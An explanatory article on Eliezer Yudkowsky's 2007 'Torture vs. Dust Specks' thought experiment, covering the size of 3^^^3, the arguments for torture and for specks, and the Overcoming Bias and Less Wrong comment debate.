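# Yudkowsky's "Torture vs. Dust Specks" (2007) and the Overcoming Bias comment debate

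## What did Yudkowsky ask, and how large is 3^^^3?

"Torture vs. Dust Specks" is a thought experiment in moral philosophy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, posted it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 30 October 2007. He asked readers whether they would prefer one person to be tortured for fifty years or an enormous number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. The dilemma is about whether very small harms, spread over enough people, can together be worse than a very large harm to one person. It has since become a standard example in arguments about utilitarianism, the view that the best choice is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally. As recently as March 2026, *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defended the choice of torture against its critics.

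### The blog and the daily series

Overcoming Bias started in November 2006 as a group blog. According to its *About* page, its theme was how to bring beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. A few dozen people wrote for it, but Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson wrote most of the posts. Hanson is an economist known for his work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* page also lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy. Yudkowsky wrote there every day from August 2007 because he suspected he could write faster if he forced himself to publish daily (Yudkowsky, 2008, *Overcoming Bias*). Early in 2009 he moved to a sister site, Less Wrong, and took his old posts with him, which is why most readers now come across the dilemma there.

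The post therefore appeared partway through an ongoing series on human rationality. LessWrong Wiki's *All Articles* page, which lists Yudkowsky's posts in order, includes several earlier ones that bear on it. He had already written about scope insensitivity, the tendency of people's feelings and judgments to change little even when the number affected changes greatly. Less than two weeks before the dilemma, he had published "Pascal's Mugging", on tiny probabilities of vast gains and losses. The post directly before it was *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, about people who end an inquiry once it reaches a welcome answer, or prolong it because the answer looks unwelcome. Yudkowsky mentioned none of these ideas in the post itself, so only a regular reader could have guessed the point he was making.

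### The text of the post

Yudkowsky's very short post opens with the saying "What's the worst that can happen?", which he calls probably a bad question to ask anyone with a creative imagination. He then narrows it to what can happen to one individual. He allows that horrible torture lasting a number of years is not quite the worst thing conceivable, but says it is among the worse things that can realistically happen to a person in today's world.

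Next he looks for the "least bad, bad thing" that can happen. He suggests a speck of dust that drifts into your eye and irritates it slightly for a moment, "barely enough to make you notice", until you blink it away. Finally, he picks a large number, 3^^^3, and explains in a few lines how to build it.

Yudkowsky then asks readers which of two events they would prefer if they had to choose one and neither would happen to them personally. Either one person will "be horribly tortured for fifty years without hope or rest", or 3^^^3 people will get dust specks in their eyes. He ends, "I think the answer is obvious. How about you?"

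He did not say which answer he had in mind. When a commenter raised this, he replied that he had deliberately withheld it because he guessed that other people would find a different answer obvious and he "didn't want to prejudice the responses". Another commenter found the post's last line odd from a writer who had warned, only days before, that what seems obvious to a speaker may not be obvious to a listener. This commenter did not find the answer obvious and asked what the point of the post was. Participants soon began calling the two answers TORTURE and SPECKS.

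### From multiplication to 3^^^3

The computer scientist Donald Knuth devised up-arrow notation for numbers too large to write in the usual way. On a keyboard the arrow becomes a caret, ^. The notation extends a pattern familiar from school, which *Knuth's Up-Arrows and the Hyper-Operators* traces from the bottom. Multiplication is repeated addition, so 3 × 3 = 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Raising to a power is repeated multiplication, so 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two arrows stand for repeated raising to a power:

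3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

The calculation starts at the right, with the topmost exponent. Starting at the left would give (3^3)^3 = 27^3, which is only 19,683.

The number after the two arrows is the number of threes in the tower, so 3^^4 is 3^(3^(3^3)), or 3^7,625,597,484,987. Googology Wiki's *Arrow notation* page gives this as about 1.258 × 10^3,638,334,640,024, which has about 3.6 trillion digits. Yudkowsky says in the post that one could still write it out on 100 square kilometres of paper. That is about right, since it would require fewer than four digits per square centimetre.

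A third arrow repeats the double-arrow operation, just as the second repeated the first:

3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3) = 3^^7,625,597,484,987

3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Yudkowsky calculates it by starting with 1 and repeatedly replacing the current number with 3 raised to that number. The first step gives 3, the second gives 27, and the 7,625,597,484,987th gives 3^^^3.

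| Step | Notation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3^^1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3^^2 | 27 |
| 3 | 3^^3 | 7,625,597,484,987 |
| 4 | 3^^4 | about 3.6 trillion digits long |
| 5 | 3^^5 | so long that the count of its digits is itself about 3.6 trillion digits long |
| 7,625,597,484,987 | 3^^^3 | the number in the dilemma |

This ladder passes familiar large quantities within its first five steps. The third step is already more than a thousand times the world's population in 2007. The known universe contains about 10^80 atoms, the figure Nesov uses for comparison in *Knuth's Up-Arrow Notation*. That number lies between the third and fourth steps but much closer to the third, since 3^168 exceeds it and the exponent at the fourth step is over seven trillion. A googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros, lies between the fourth and fifth steps. Several commenters used a googolplex, which is minute compared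 with 3^^^3, when they wanted a huge number of their own.

The number 3^^^3 is a power of 3 whose exponent is itself a tower of 7,625,597,484,986 threes, which nobody could write out. It is easy to misread the notation as 3^3, which is only 27. A more tempting mistake is to read it as 3 raised to the power 7,625,597,484,987, because that figure appears in the definition. But that number is 3^^4, a tower of only four threes.

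Dividing 3^^^3 by the number of atoms in the universe hardly reduces it. The number is a power of 3 whose exponent is too long to write out, and the division subtracts only about 168 from that exponent. Yudkowsky said in a later comment that he had "used a number large enough to make math unnecessary". This is true in the sense that any estimate of how much worse torture is than a speck, if it can be written as an ordinary figure, is far smaller than 3^^^3.

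The number's size also depends on its base. Replacing the first 3 with a 2 gives 2^^^3, which is only 65,536, according to the mathematics magazine Plus. A few commenters typed 3^^^^3 instead of Yudkowsky's number. The extra arrow makes it far larger, equal to 3^^^(3^^^3). All of these numbers are finite, so one commenter who replaced 3^^^3 with an infinite population changed the question.

### Disutility, aggregation and "all else equal"

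Much of the argument in the comments used terms from utilitarianism and economics. Disutility is a numerical measure of how bad an outcome is. Aggregation means combining harms to different people into one overall judgment of badness. Aggregation is additive if the total badness is the sum of the harms to each person.

Suppose a speck has disutility d for the person who gets it, and fifty years of torture has disutility D. If aggregation is additive, specks for N people are worse than the torture whenever

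N × d > D

or, put another way, whenever N is greater than D divided by d. As long as d is above zero and D is finite, some number of people will satisfy this. An early commenter thought the whole problem came down to the left-hand side: is the disutility of a speck for N people really N times the disutility for one?

There are other ways to aggregate welfare. One participant said that his morality maximised average welfare while also avoiding extreme individual suffering. Another, writing years later, considered judging a population by the happiness of its worst-off member. Several commenters denied that harms to different people combine into any total.

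"All else equal" means that the two outcomes differ only in the harms described. There are no knock-on effects, such as someone crashing a car because of a blink, or the torture brutalising the people who carry it out. The phrase comes from Hanson's first comment on the dilemma and does not appear in the post.

### What Yudkowsky specified, and what he left open

The post asks whether it would be better for one person to be tortured for fifty years without hope or rest, or for exactly 3^^^3 people to each get a dust speck in the eye, an irritation that ends with a blink. The person choosing has to pick one of these outcomes and will not be harmed by either.

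Yudkowsky wrote in a later comment that he had specified in the original puzzle that the specks had no distant consequences, such as car crashes. The post contains no such statement. It does describe the speck as barely noticeable, which at least one early commenter read as excluding side effects. Others did not, and one of the first questions in the thread was whether the comparison included the "huge ripple effect" of putting dust in so many eyes. The post gives even less detail about the effects of the torture, since Yudkowsky does not say whether the victim recovers or how the torture affects anyone else.

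The number of specks per person is also slightly unclear. Earlier, the post describes a single speck, but the question has people getting "dust specks in their eyes". Nearly everyone took this to mean one each, which is plainly what Yudkowsky intended. It is less clear whether that speck is in addition to the ones people get anyway or the only one they ever get, and a commenter on the follow-up post thought his answer might depend on this.

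Readers found other gaps. One asked whether the 3^^^3 people had normal lives or existed only for this experience, and another asked whether the choice would recur. It might also matter whether other people face the same choice, and whether the specks all arrive at once. Yudkowsky does not say who the torture victim is or who selects them, so one commenter nominated whoever had forced the choice on him. Another complained that the post gave no outcome for someone who refuses to choose.

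Yudkowsky asks which outcome the reader would "prefer". He does not ask the reader to carry out the torture, and he does not say who would. Someone could think the specks are the worse outcome and still think it wrong to torture a person to prevent them, but the post does not address whether it would be wrong.

### The order of events

Most of the first replies favoured SPECKS or questioned the terms of the problem. After 26 comments, Hanson wrote that "the obvious answer is TORTURE, all else equal", and that he was pretty sure Yudkowsky found it obvious too. He added that nobody else had said so. A commenter called Benquo pointed out that he and Sebastian Hagen had already chosen TORTURE, though Benquo had made his answer conditional on his arithmetic.

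Yudkowsky, who had still not given his own view, complained that people were finding "interesting ways of avoiding the question". He expanded the complaint into a second post, "A Case Study of Motivated Continuation", directed at readers who had declined to state a preference. According to the timestamps on GreaterWrong (2007), an alternative site for reading Less Wrong, the original appeared at 2:50 UTC on 30 October and the follow-up at 1:27 UTC on 31 October. In the follow-up he described himself as "on board with" the commenters who chose TORTURE. He then gave his full answer in the original thread, writing that Hanson was correct and that the main instinct behind SPECKS was scope insensitivity.

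After 85 comments, Hanson observed that he and Yudkowsky seemed to be in the minority, and took some comfort in thinking that they knew decision theory better than most. Paul Gowder, one of the sharpest critics in the thread, replied that expertise in moral philosophy might be relevant too.

Yudkowsky returned to the dilemma in two January 2008 essays, "Circular Altruism" and "The 'Intuitions' Behind 'Utilitarianism'". The second replied to Gowder on whether the case for TORTURE rests on intuition, and by then Yudkowsky had reduced the number of specks to a googolplex. Less Wrong readers revisited the posts in October 2011, when MinibearRex (2011) opened a new discussion of the follow-up as part of a series rerunning Yudkowsky's old posts. People also kept commenting on the original, which now has 633 comments on GreaterWrong.

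## Why did Hanson and Yudkowsky choose torture?

Hanson gave no argument when he called TORTURE the obvious answer, all else equal. He thought many of the earlier commenters "probably know in their hearts torture is the right choice", and asked what their failure to say so implied about "our abilities in moral reasoning". Benquo and Hagen had already voted for TORTURE, and Benquo asked whether Hanson considered their votes "weasel answers". Hanson replied that Benquo's first answer seemed equivocal, but that Hagen's had seemed so only on a first reading.

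Later, when TORTURE still looked like a minority view, Hanson proposed counting who took each side and comparing their relevant expertise. A few readers volunteered theirs, including a cell biologist who had chosen SPECKS and someone who studied probability and cognitive biases as a hobby and had chosen TORTURE. Another reader objected that the sample was self-selected. People who knew Yudkowsky's writing well could guess that he favoured TORTURE, so they had less reason to comment, and few people like to defend an unpopular view in public. If so, the thread understated the support for TORTURE. Hanson would still have needed an argument for his choice, because even a perfect count would only have shown which experts agreed with him.

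### Hanson's distrust of intuition

The closest Hanson came to an argument for choosing torture is in his earlier work on moral intuition. In *Why health is not special*, Hanson (2002) compared moral reasoning to fitting a curve to scattered data points, where the points are intuitions about particular cases and the curve is a set of moral principles. He argued that the more error people expect in their intuitions, the simpler the principles they should prefer. He thought this "might, but need not" lead them to a principle as simple as utilitarianism.

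In 2009 Hanson wrote on his blog that he knew of no moral intuition stronger than the idea that satisfying more of anyone's wants makes things better, if nothing else changes. His fellow economist Caplan (2009) asked why he was so humble about facts and so confident in his "One Moral Principle". Hanson answered that he did not mean to be very confident in the general rule, but that he was less confident in most intuitions about specific cases, which usually concern hypothetical situations far from a person's experience.

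None of these passages mentions the dilemma, but it is hard to think of a case further from anyone's experience. On this view, the strong feeling that SPECKS must be right is a doubtful data point, and a simple rule about adding up harms deserves more trust. But people learned that rule from small numbers too, so applying it to 3^^^3 people extends the curve far beyond the data. A commenter called Norman also objected that a simple curve helps with random errors but does not correct a bias that pushes all the points the same way. Hanson replied that such errors should make people even more wary of patterns in their intuitions.

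Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's choice of TORTURE but not with his preference for simple moral principles. In 2009, he argued that human values are complicated and that people have enough evidence about them, even if it is noisy, to justify describing them in more than a few short sentences. He preferred to ask which moral situations are alike and to require similar answers for them. He therefore needed a different argument for TORTURE.

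### Scope insensitivity

When Yudkowsky revealed his answer, he blamed scope insensitivity for the appeal of SPECKS. His earlier post on the subject opened with a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, who asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Groups told that the ponds affected 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds a year offered $80, $78 and $88 respectively. According to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and decide what to pay from that image. Someone who thinks of 3^^^3 specks may similarly picture one person blinking.

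Economists who defend this kind of survey have pointed out that the bird questionnaire also described the losses as percentages, from much less than 1% to about 2% of the bird population, so respondents may reasonably have thought all three were small. Other surveys have found either no effect of scale or a logarithmic one, in which each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. So people do respond weakly to large numbers, but not always as weakly as the bird survey suggests. *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, Bentham's Bulldog's 2026 follow-up to the essay, makes the same argument, listing our poor intuitions about big numbers among five reasons for choosing torture.

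A bias could explain why so many people chose SPECKS without showing that they were wrong. Yudkowsky doubted that they would have answered differently if he had written 3^^^^3. People who cannot grasp the number would give the same answer for either number, but so would people who believe on principle that no number of specks can outweigh torture. One commenter complained that the diagnosis assumes people are attempting a utilitarian calculation and failing at it. It did fit some readers, including one who noticed an intuition that "likes to round 3^^^3 down to something around twenty" and ended up choosing TORTURE. But another said that even an infinite number of specks would be preferable to the torture, so a larger number could not change their answer.

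Yudkowsky also thought the bias did practical damage. Suppose one skydiving trip warms the world by 0.000001 degrees Celsius. If a billion people ignore this harm because it is spread so thinly, and each takes a trip, they warm the world by 1,000 degrees. This is a good reason to take small shared harms seriously, but the case differs from the dilemma because the same people suffer all of the warming, while each person in the dilemma gets a single speck.

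A later commenter pointed out that people may also fail to imagine how bad fifty years of torture would be, which would push them towards TORTURE. Whether this error could be large enough to matter depends on the arithmetic.

### The break-even number

Suppose that one second of torture is as bad as a billion dust specks. Fifty years contain about 1.58 billion seconds, so the torture is as bad as

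1.58 × 10^9 × 10^9 ≈ 1.6 × 10^18 specks

If the harms simply add up, this is also the number of people at which the two outcomes are equally bad. It lies between 3^38 and 3^39. With more people, the specks are worse.

The billion is a guess, but changing it makes very little difference. Tripling the number of specks that equal a second of torture adds one to the exponent of 3.

| Specks as bad as one second of torture | Break-even number of people | As a power of 3 |
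|---|---|---|
| a million | 1.6 × 10^15 | between 3^31 and 3^32 |
| a billion | 1.6 × 10^18 | between 3^38 and 3^39 |
| 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^36 | between 3^75 and 3^76 |
| 10^100 | 1.6 × 10^109 | between 3^228 and 3^229 |

Michael Vassar, another commenter who chose TORTURE, thought a second of torture was clearly less than 10^27 times as bad as a speck. He would have given the same answer for about 10^46 people, his estimate of how many could live in artificial habitats built in one galaxy. Even if a second of torture were 10^27 times as bad as a speck, 10^46 specks would be more than a billion times the number needed to equal the 50 years of torture.

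Every figure in the table is tiny compared with 3^^^3, so even an error by a factor of a trillion trillion would not reverse the result. But the calculation assumes that some exchange rate exists and that harms to different people add up without limit. People who reject either assumption can accept every line of the table and still choose SPECKS.

### Individual risk

Hagen's argument does not begin by adding up harms to different people. He considered the choice from the position of each of the 3^^^3 people, who could either get a speck for certain or face a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of fifty years of torture. He thought the risk was clearly better, because the probability is so close to zero. With d for the disutility of a speck and D for that of the torture, the expected harm from the risk is D divided by 3^^^3. The risk is therefore better whenever

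D / 3^^^3 < d

This is the same condition as before, with both sides divided by the number of people. But the comparison is now between possible outcomes for one person, and people make such comparisons all the time. They cross roads and eat food that might poison them, accepting risks far greater than 1 in 3^^^3 for minor conveniences.

In James Miller's version, most people would rather blink than get dust in their eye. But they cannot see while blinking, which makes them very slightly more likely to fall into the hands of a sadist who will torture them for fifty years. Miller argued that this extra risk, however small, is greater than 1 in 3^^^3. A 1 in 3^^^3 risk of torture is therefore better than a blink, and a blink is better than a speck, so by transitivity the risk is better than the speck.

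Some readers objected that time passes, and kidnappings happen, whether or not anyone blinks. A defender of the argument replied that the comparison is with someone who keeps their eyes open for the same fraction of a second. Another reader noted that Miller's assumption would mean several kidnappings a day on a planet of 3^^^3 people. The defender accepted this as a natural result of so large a population. The assumption that blinking makes capture more likely overall is weaker, since someone who blinks to keep the dust out may see better a moment later. The argument from ordinary risks does not depend on this assumption.

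A more serious reply is that considering these gambles individually obscures the certainty that someone will be tortured. If 3^^^3 people each take an equal share of the risk in a single lottery, one of them will definitely be tortured. The commenter who made this point imagined facing the choice every day for more than 3^^^3 days, and would always take the speck because fifty years of torture would otherwise be inevitable. Another commenter, Recovering Irrationalist, answered that it would not be inevitable, just as six dice often show no ones. With 3^^^3 separate chances, the probability of escaping torture is about 37%, although the average is still one period of torture. That corrects the example, but the victim in the original dilemma still has no chance of escape.

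Andrew Macdonald posed a related case in which one person lives 3^^^3 lives and must accept either an extra dust speck in each life or fifty years of torture in one. Some readers chose the torture and others the specks, even though all the harms fall on the same person. The disagreement is therefore not only about whether harms to different people can be added together.

In a 2026 comment reproduced in *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley restated the risk argument using a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows which person they will turn out to be. Each person can then have either a certain speck or a tiny risk of torture. Thornley argued that if the risk is small enough, everyone is better off taking it, so the person choosing should pick torture. (His comment mixes up the labels of the two options at the end, but his reasoning supports only torture.) He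 said such arguments derive from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that an impartial judge should choose as if equally likely to be anyone affected.

Behind the veil, the victim and the people with specks all had the same prospects, which is a reason to treat the torture as a risk even when someone is certain to suffer it. That may not justify the outcome to the victim afterwards. The philosopher John Rawls, who also used a veil of ignorance, thought people behind it would give priority to the worst-off position in society, which here would favour SPECKS.

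Ibrahim Dagher, who defends bounded disutility, would refuse the gamble even for himself. He imagined a world with one torture victim and more than 3^^^3 speck victims, and said he would rather get a speck for certain, even a slightly worse one, than enter that world without knowing who he would be. But he also called the risk argument the one that really worries him. Bentham's Bulldog replied that anyone who thinks avoiding any risk of torture matters more than avoiding any mild discomfort should not scratch an itchy nose if doing so raised the chance of torture by one in a googolplex, and almost nobody lives that way. Dagher could still say that people ignore such risks because they cannot think about them clearly, but he would then need to explain why his intuition about an even smaller risk is reliable.

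A reader of the original essay by Bentham's Bulldog used the veil of ignorance to argue for SPECKS. The reader would refuse to enter a world in which one person in a trillion is tortured so that the others can avoid a tiny irritation. But a trillion people are far too few to test the argument. If a second of torture is as bad as a billion specks, the harms break even only with more than a million times as many people, so someone who simply adds up the harms would also refuse.

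Another reader, Skeptasmic, argued that nearly anyone would accept a speck to spare a stranger any chance of torture, even if they were in no danger themselves. Bentham's Bulldog replied that fully informed people would prefer the torture because so many specks are worse, but this assumes the conclusion. A better reply would have been to ask whether people really would accept a speck to remove a 1 in 3^^^3 risk from a stranger, since that is each person's share of the rescue. Every day, people leave strangers exposed to much larger risks that they could remove with little effort.

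### Repeating the choice

Benquo argued that a choice should still look right when repeated many times. Choosing SPECKS a billion times would inflict a great deal of suffering on each of 3^^^3 people, while choosing TORTURE a billion times would torture a billion people. He compared this to multiplying both sides of a ratio. If the specks are worse than the torture after many repetitions, they must be worse the first time too.

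Another commenter supposed that the same choice came up 10^17 times over fifty years. Choosing SPECKS every time would send more than 60 million specks a second into every eye, enough to blind all 3^^^3 people. Choosing TORTURE every time would produce 10^17 victims. SPECKS would therefore blind 3^^^3 divided by 10^17 people for each victim spared, vastly more than the population of the Earth. The commenter doubted that anyone would blind everyone on Earth to save one person from torture.

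But many specks in one eye are worse than the same number spread among many people. As one early commenter put it, 36,000 people with one speck each seem better off than one person who gets ten specks a second for an hour. In the repeated case, the specks cause blindness only by accumulating. Benquo's ratio works only if each new speck adds the same amount of harm, and he did say his argument assumed the specks were additive. Yudkowsky held that the repeated choice is wrong because the individual choice is wrong. A later comment in that exchange limited this principle to cases with "no special inflection points", and going blind is surely such a point.

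The objection defeats Benquo's proof but does not by itself justify choosing SPECKS. Suppose the harm to one person grows with the square of the number of specks. The first speck then does only 1/10^34 of the harm of all 10^17. Even so, 3^^^3 harms of that size would together be far worse than the torture, provided the harms to different people add up. The repetition argument cannot establish that they do.

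### Flat aggregation and the adapting victim

Yudkowsky replied to people who doubted simple addition that making each extra speck count for somewhat less would not be enough to justify choosing the specks. An alternative rule would have to be extreme enough to reduce 3^^^3 to a small constant, which he described as "effectively flat".

This is right about most of the obvious alternatives. Taking the square root of 3^^^3 only halves its exponent, and taking the logarithm to base 3 removes one three from a tower of more than seven trillion. Even the logarithmic response that some surveys found would therefore favour TORTURE, if people applied it consistently. One commenter proposed a rule that does keep the total small. It counts the nth person's speck as only 1/n² of a full speck, so the total stays below about 1.65 specks however many people there are. This is a form of bounded disutility,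 so it meets Yudkowsky's condition rather than refuting it.

His condition requires a rule to be flat at numbers like 3^^^3, but the rule could still rise steadily up to billions or trillions of people. Someone who used such a rule would pay a hundred times more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000, so rejecting simple addition does not commit anyone to the insensitivity in the bird survey.

Yudkowsky added that if either harm failed to add up linearly, it should be the torture, because the victim could get used to it over fifty years, while each person hit by a speck gets only one and has no chance to adapt. He wrote that the only person who could be "acclimating" to 3^^^3 was the bystander contemplating it. Commenters replied that he had specified torture "without hope or rest", which seems to rule out adaptation, and one accused him of adding facts to his own puzzle. Another thought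 there was nothing in a single speck to get used to. A later commenter who had lived with severe chronic pain wrote that people may adjust to being in pain without the pain going away.

The critics have the better reading of the post, but his main argument does not depend on the victim adapting to the torture. Suppose the torture instead became twice as bad every year. Multiplying the badness of the whole torture by 2^50 would more than account for this. If each second of torture counted as a billion specks before that multiplication, the break-even number of specks would still be less than 3^70.

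## Do the specks count, do accidents matter, and can anyone judge such a number?

The case for TORTURE rests on multiplying the harm of one speck by the number of people who get one. Many commenters disputed the assumptions behind this calculation. Some thought a speck did no harm, some thought it would do far more harm than Yudkowsky allowed, and others thought nobody could answer a question that involved so large a number or gave so little detail.

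### A speck that rounds to zero

If one speck does no harm, 3^^^3 specks do none either. One commenter who took this view compared the speck to the radiation from standing in front of a microwave oven for ten seconds. The commenter admitted that someone among 3^^^3 people must be close enough to cancer for even this to matter, "but no, that rounds down to 0". Another compared the speck to a homeopathic remedy diluted to one part in 10^60, which is too weak to do any good. But almost every dose of such a remedy contains none of the original substance, whereas every person in the dilemma gets a whole speck.

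Another commenter pointed out that people shrug off harms too small to be worth seeking redress for, so in an ordinary sense a tiny harm is not a wrong. The commenter noted that class action lawsuits do add such harms together, but doubted that our moral intuitions are based on lawsuits. The habit of shrugging off tiny harms may be why nobody would blame a person who let a speck drift into someone's eye. But Yudkowsky asked which outcome is preferable, and one outcome can be slightly worse than another without anyone having done wrong.

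Yudkowsky had also introduced the speck as the "least bad, bad thing" that can happen to a person. One commenter therefore told readers who rounded it to zero to replace it with something slightly worse, and doubted that they would then find choosing torture any less shocking. A commenter who had rounded the speck to zero saw that a larger harm would not round to zero, but had no criterion for where the rounding should stop.

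Yudkowsky asked those who chose SPECKS whether they would pay a single penny to avoid the specks. He later explained that he meant all of them, since for one speck he would rather have the penny. The answers varied:

- One person would probably not pay, because avoiding a speck was not worth the effort of deciding.
- Another would pay a penny and more, but only to avoid responsibility for the unintended consequences of so many specks.
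- A third would pay, but could not think of any sum they would rather keep than spend on saving someone from torture.
- Years later, a fourth would not pay one cent to keep the specks out of 3^^^3 people's eyes.

A penny is so little that refusing to pay it to prevent all the specks is good evidence that a person counts them as nothing. Anyone who would pay it for the sake of the people who would get the specks needs another reason to choose SPECKS. The third person apparently had one, since they ranked torture above any amount of money. The second person's answer is harder to interpret, because paying to avoid side effects does not show that they thought the speck itself was bad.

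One commenter who had rounded the speck to zero then imagined all the specks going to a million people, one per second for the rest of their lives. The commenter preferred the torture to that, and concluded that a single speck must be bad after all. Someone replied that drinking ten litres of water in an hour is fatal, but this does not make every drink of water bad. That is a fair answer about the first speck, but at some point in the series an extra speck does make things worse. Another commenter suggested that a vast number of the 3^^^3 people might already be having dust thrown in their eyes constantly.

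Someone could also accept that a speck is bad but claim that the harm is absurdly small. One reader proposed a disutility of 1 divided by Graham's number. Graham's number is far larger even than 3^^^3, so all the specks together would still amount to almost nothing. Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of answer, writing, "There are no natural utility differences that large." The torture would have to be more than 3^^^3 times as bad as a speck, and it is hard to see what about the two experiences could justify such a ratio.

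Yudkowsky conceded that SPECKS is a consistent choice for someone who has no preference at all between one speck and none. He suspected that many people who chose SPECKS would have stated a preference had they not known where the dilemma was heading. At least one later reader seems to have been sincerely indifferent, and was unsure whether it would be worth pressing a button to rid the world of dust specks, side effects aside. But this reader also wondered whether Yudkowsky had been imagining something more like a slightly painful splinter. Choosing SPECKS out of indifference to a speck leaves open what someone would choose if the alternative to torture were 3^^^3 splinters.

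### Accidents and other side effects

The commenter J Thomas thought the specks would kill people. If even one person in a hundred billion is driving when the speck arrives and dies in a crash, the number of deaths is tremendous. If one in a hundred quadrillion survives a crash but spends the next fifty years in pain, the specks also cause a tremendous amount of torture. Thomas added that one in a hundred decillion might be working in a nuclear power plant.

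Dividing 3^^^3 by a hundred quadrillion hardly reduces it. On these figures, choosing SPECKS would put vastly more people through fifty years of pain than choosing TORTURE, and would also cause all the deaths, so even someone who believes that no number of blinks could be as bad as torture would have to choose TORTURE. One participant who had chosen SPECKS said the possibility of car crashes was the only reason they could see to change their answer. A commenter on the follow-up post chose the dust if Yudkowsky meant only a speck's worth of discomfort, and the torture if he meant real specks in people's eyes.

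Others replied that the case excludes accidents. The commenter g thought Yudkowsky wanted readers to assume no knock-on effects on either side. The post does not say this, though Yudkowsky later claimed to have specified it, and even a barely noticeable irritation could distract a driver. Excluding accidents is still the sensible reading, because if they counted, the choice would be between one victim of prolonged agony and an enormous number of such victims, and there would be no dilemma.

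The accidents favour TORTURE only if the average side effect is harmful. If it were even slightly good, SPECKS would be an enormously good outcome. Hagen told J Thomas that the specks might benefit a small fraction of people, but that the average effect, though hard to estimate, was probably negative because specks mostly disrupt people's thinking. Another commenter, Jef, suggested that such a mild irritant might stimulate useful adaptations. Another participant thought that with so much uncertainty it might be more prudent to change one life drastically than to change so many lives very slightly.

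In the comments on the follow-up post, outeast, who had chosen SPECKS, observed that these speculations were one-sided because nobody had counted the side effects of the torture, such as the cost of training torturers, the trauma they would suffer, or the "wear and tear on electrodes". Outeast guessed that people who thought SPECKS was obviously right had suspected a trick and gone looking for it.

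Later commenters considered the wider effects of torture, such as the fear it causes in people who know it could happen to them and the precedent set by approving it. Yudkowsky thought none of this could matter unless the consequences were larger than the observable universe. The only limit he was willing to set was that the torture had no lasting consequences larger than "a moderately sized galaxy". This is reasonable if the effects stay local. But one commenter pointed out that hearing about someone's torture is a bigger irritation than a dust speck. If all 3^^^3 people heard about it, TORTURE would cause as many irritations as SPECKS, each one worse, and the side effects would be a reason to choose SPECKS. Yudkowsky's galaxy limit excludes this possibility, but the original post did not include that limit.

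### A number beyond comprehension

The commenter g felt both that no number of specks can outweigh torture and that enough repetitions can make any small harm arbitrarily awful. These intuitions conflict, and neither developed to deal with numbers like 3^^^3, so g distrusted whichever answer seemed obvious. Another commenter went further and said that the question could not meaningfully be asked. Someone else, who still preferred the specks, replied that people reason about infinite quantities all the time and reach meaningful conclusions.

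When Yudkowsky complained that people were avoiding the question, g asked what was disreputable about declining to answer. g argued that people had excellent reason to distrust their judgment about the case and didn't need an answer. Yudkowsky replied that people nearly always have reason to distrust their judgment and have to choose anyway, because "inaction is also a choice". He answered the point about need with a comparison to software testing. If an input crashes a program, the programmer should fix the flaw it reveals, even if no user would ever enter that input.

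One reader asked why anyone took the dilemma more seriously than a choice between killing Santa Claus and killing the Easter Bunny. Yudkowsky replied that choosing between Santa Claus and the Easter Bunny would be an important question only for someone who had trouble deciding, and that he would definitely kill the Easter Bunny.

In response, g accepted that Yudkowsky had found a bug and congratulated him, but did not see why this meant anyone had to choose. Under the follow-up post, g argued that a finite brain needs preferences that are simple enough to use in real time and work well in situations that might actually arise. In the dilemma, g's preferences gave a result with "error bars" much larger than the result itself. A perfect set of preferences would not do this, but g saw no reason to think that settling such a remote case would improve decisions about ordinary ones. Trying to settle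 it might be like applying quantum mechanics at a scale of 10^-(10^100) metres.

This is a good defence of leaving the question open. Yudkowsky's analogy would be more persuasive if the same flaw also caused mistakes with ordinary inputs, as he thought scope insensitivity did. But g could correct those mistakes without settling the case of 3^^^3 specks. The defence is weaker if the two intuitions still conflict at smaller numbers. In the earlier break-even calculation, the specks were worse than the torture at about 2 × 10^18 people. That is over a hundred million times the world's population, but people can write the number down and compare it with others.

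Professional philosophers have had a similar dispute. In *Intuitions about large number cases* (2013), Theron Pummer asked whether any number of very mild hangnail pains, each felt by a different person, would be worse than two years of excruciating torture for one person. Many people think no number would be. Pummer called philosophers who distrust this intuition "Large Number Sceptics" and listed John Broome, Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö among them. They accept that people can calculate with large numbers but doubt that anyone can adequately imagine what the calculation describes, such as billions of years of hangnail pain. Pummer argued that the common answer has decent intuitive support that does not depend on imagining very large numbers. If he is right, pointing out how badly people grasp 3^^^3 is not enough to dismiss SPECKS.

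A later Less Wrong commenter accepted that the human brain cannot handle such numbers, but did not want to correct their moral judgments for this bias. They would correct their factual beliefs, because there is a model of an ideally rational agent to aim for. They knew of no model of an ideally moral agent, and doubted that one existed, so they preferred to keep their moral judgments, bugs included. Unlike g, who distrusted the intuition, this commenter was therefore free to act on it.

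### Are there that many different people?

A separate objection is that 3^^^3 different people could not exist. *3^^^3 holes and &lt;10^(3*10^31) pigeons (or vice versa)*, a later Less Wrong post, supports this with a calculation. Suppose a being has 10^30 parts, and each part can be in any of 10^30 states. The number of possible beings is then

(10^30)^(10^30) = 10^(3×10^31)

This is more than 3^^4 but far less than 3^^5, so it is tiny compared with 3^^^3. Most of the people in the dilemma would therefore have to be exact copies of many others, with the same experiences. Tom McCabe had made a similar point in the original thread, arguing that so much duplication would greatly reduce the disutility of the specks. One commenter replied by asking what was wrong with considering the choice from the position of each affected person, whether or not that person was unique.

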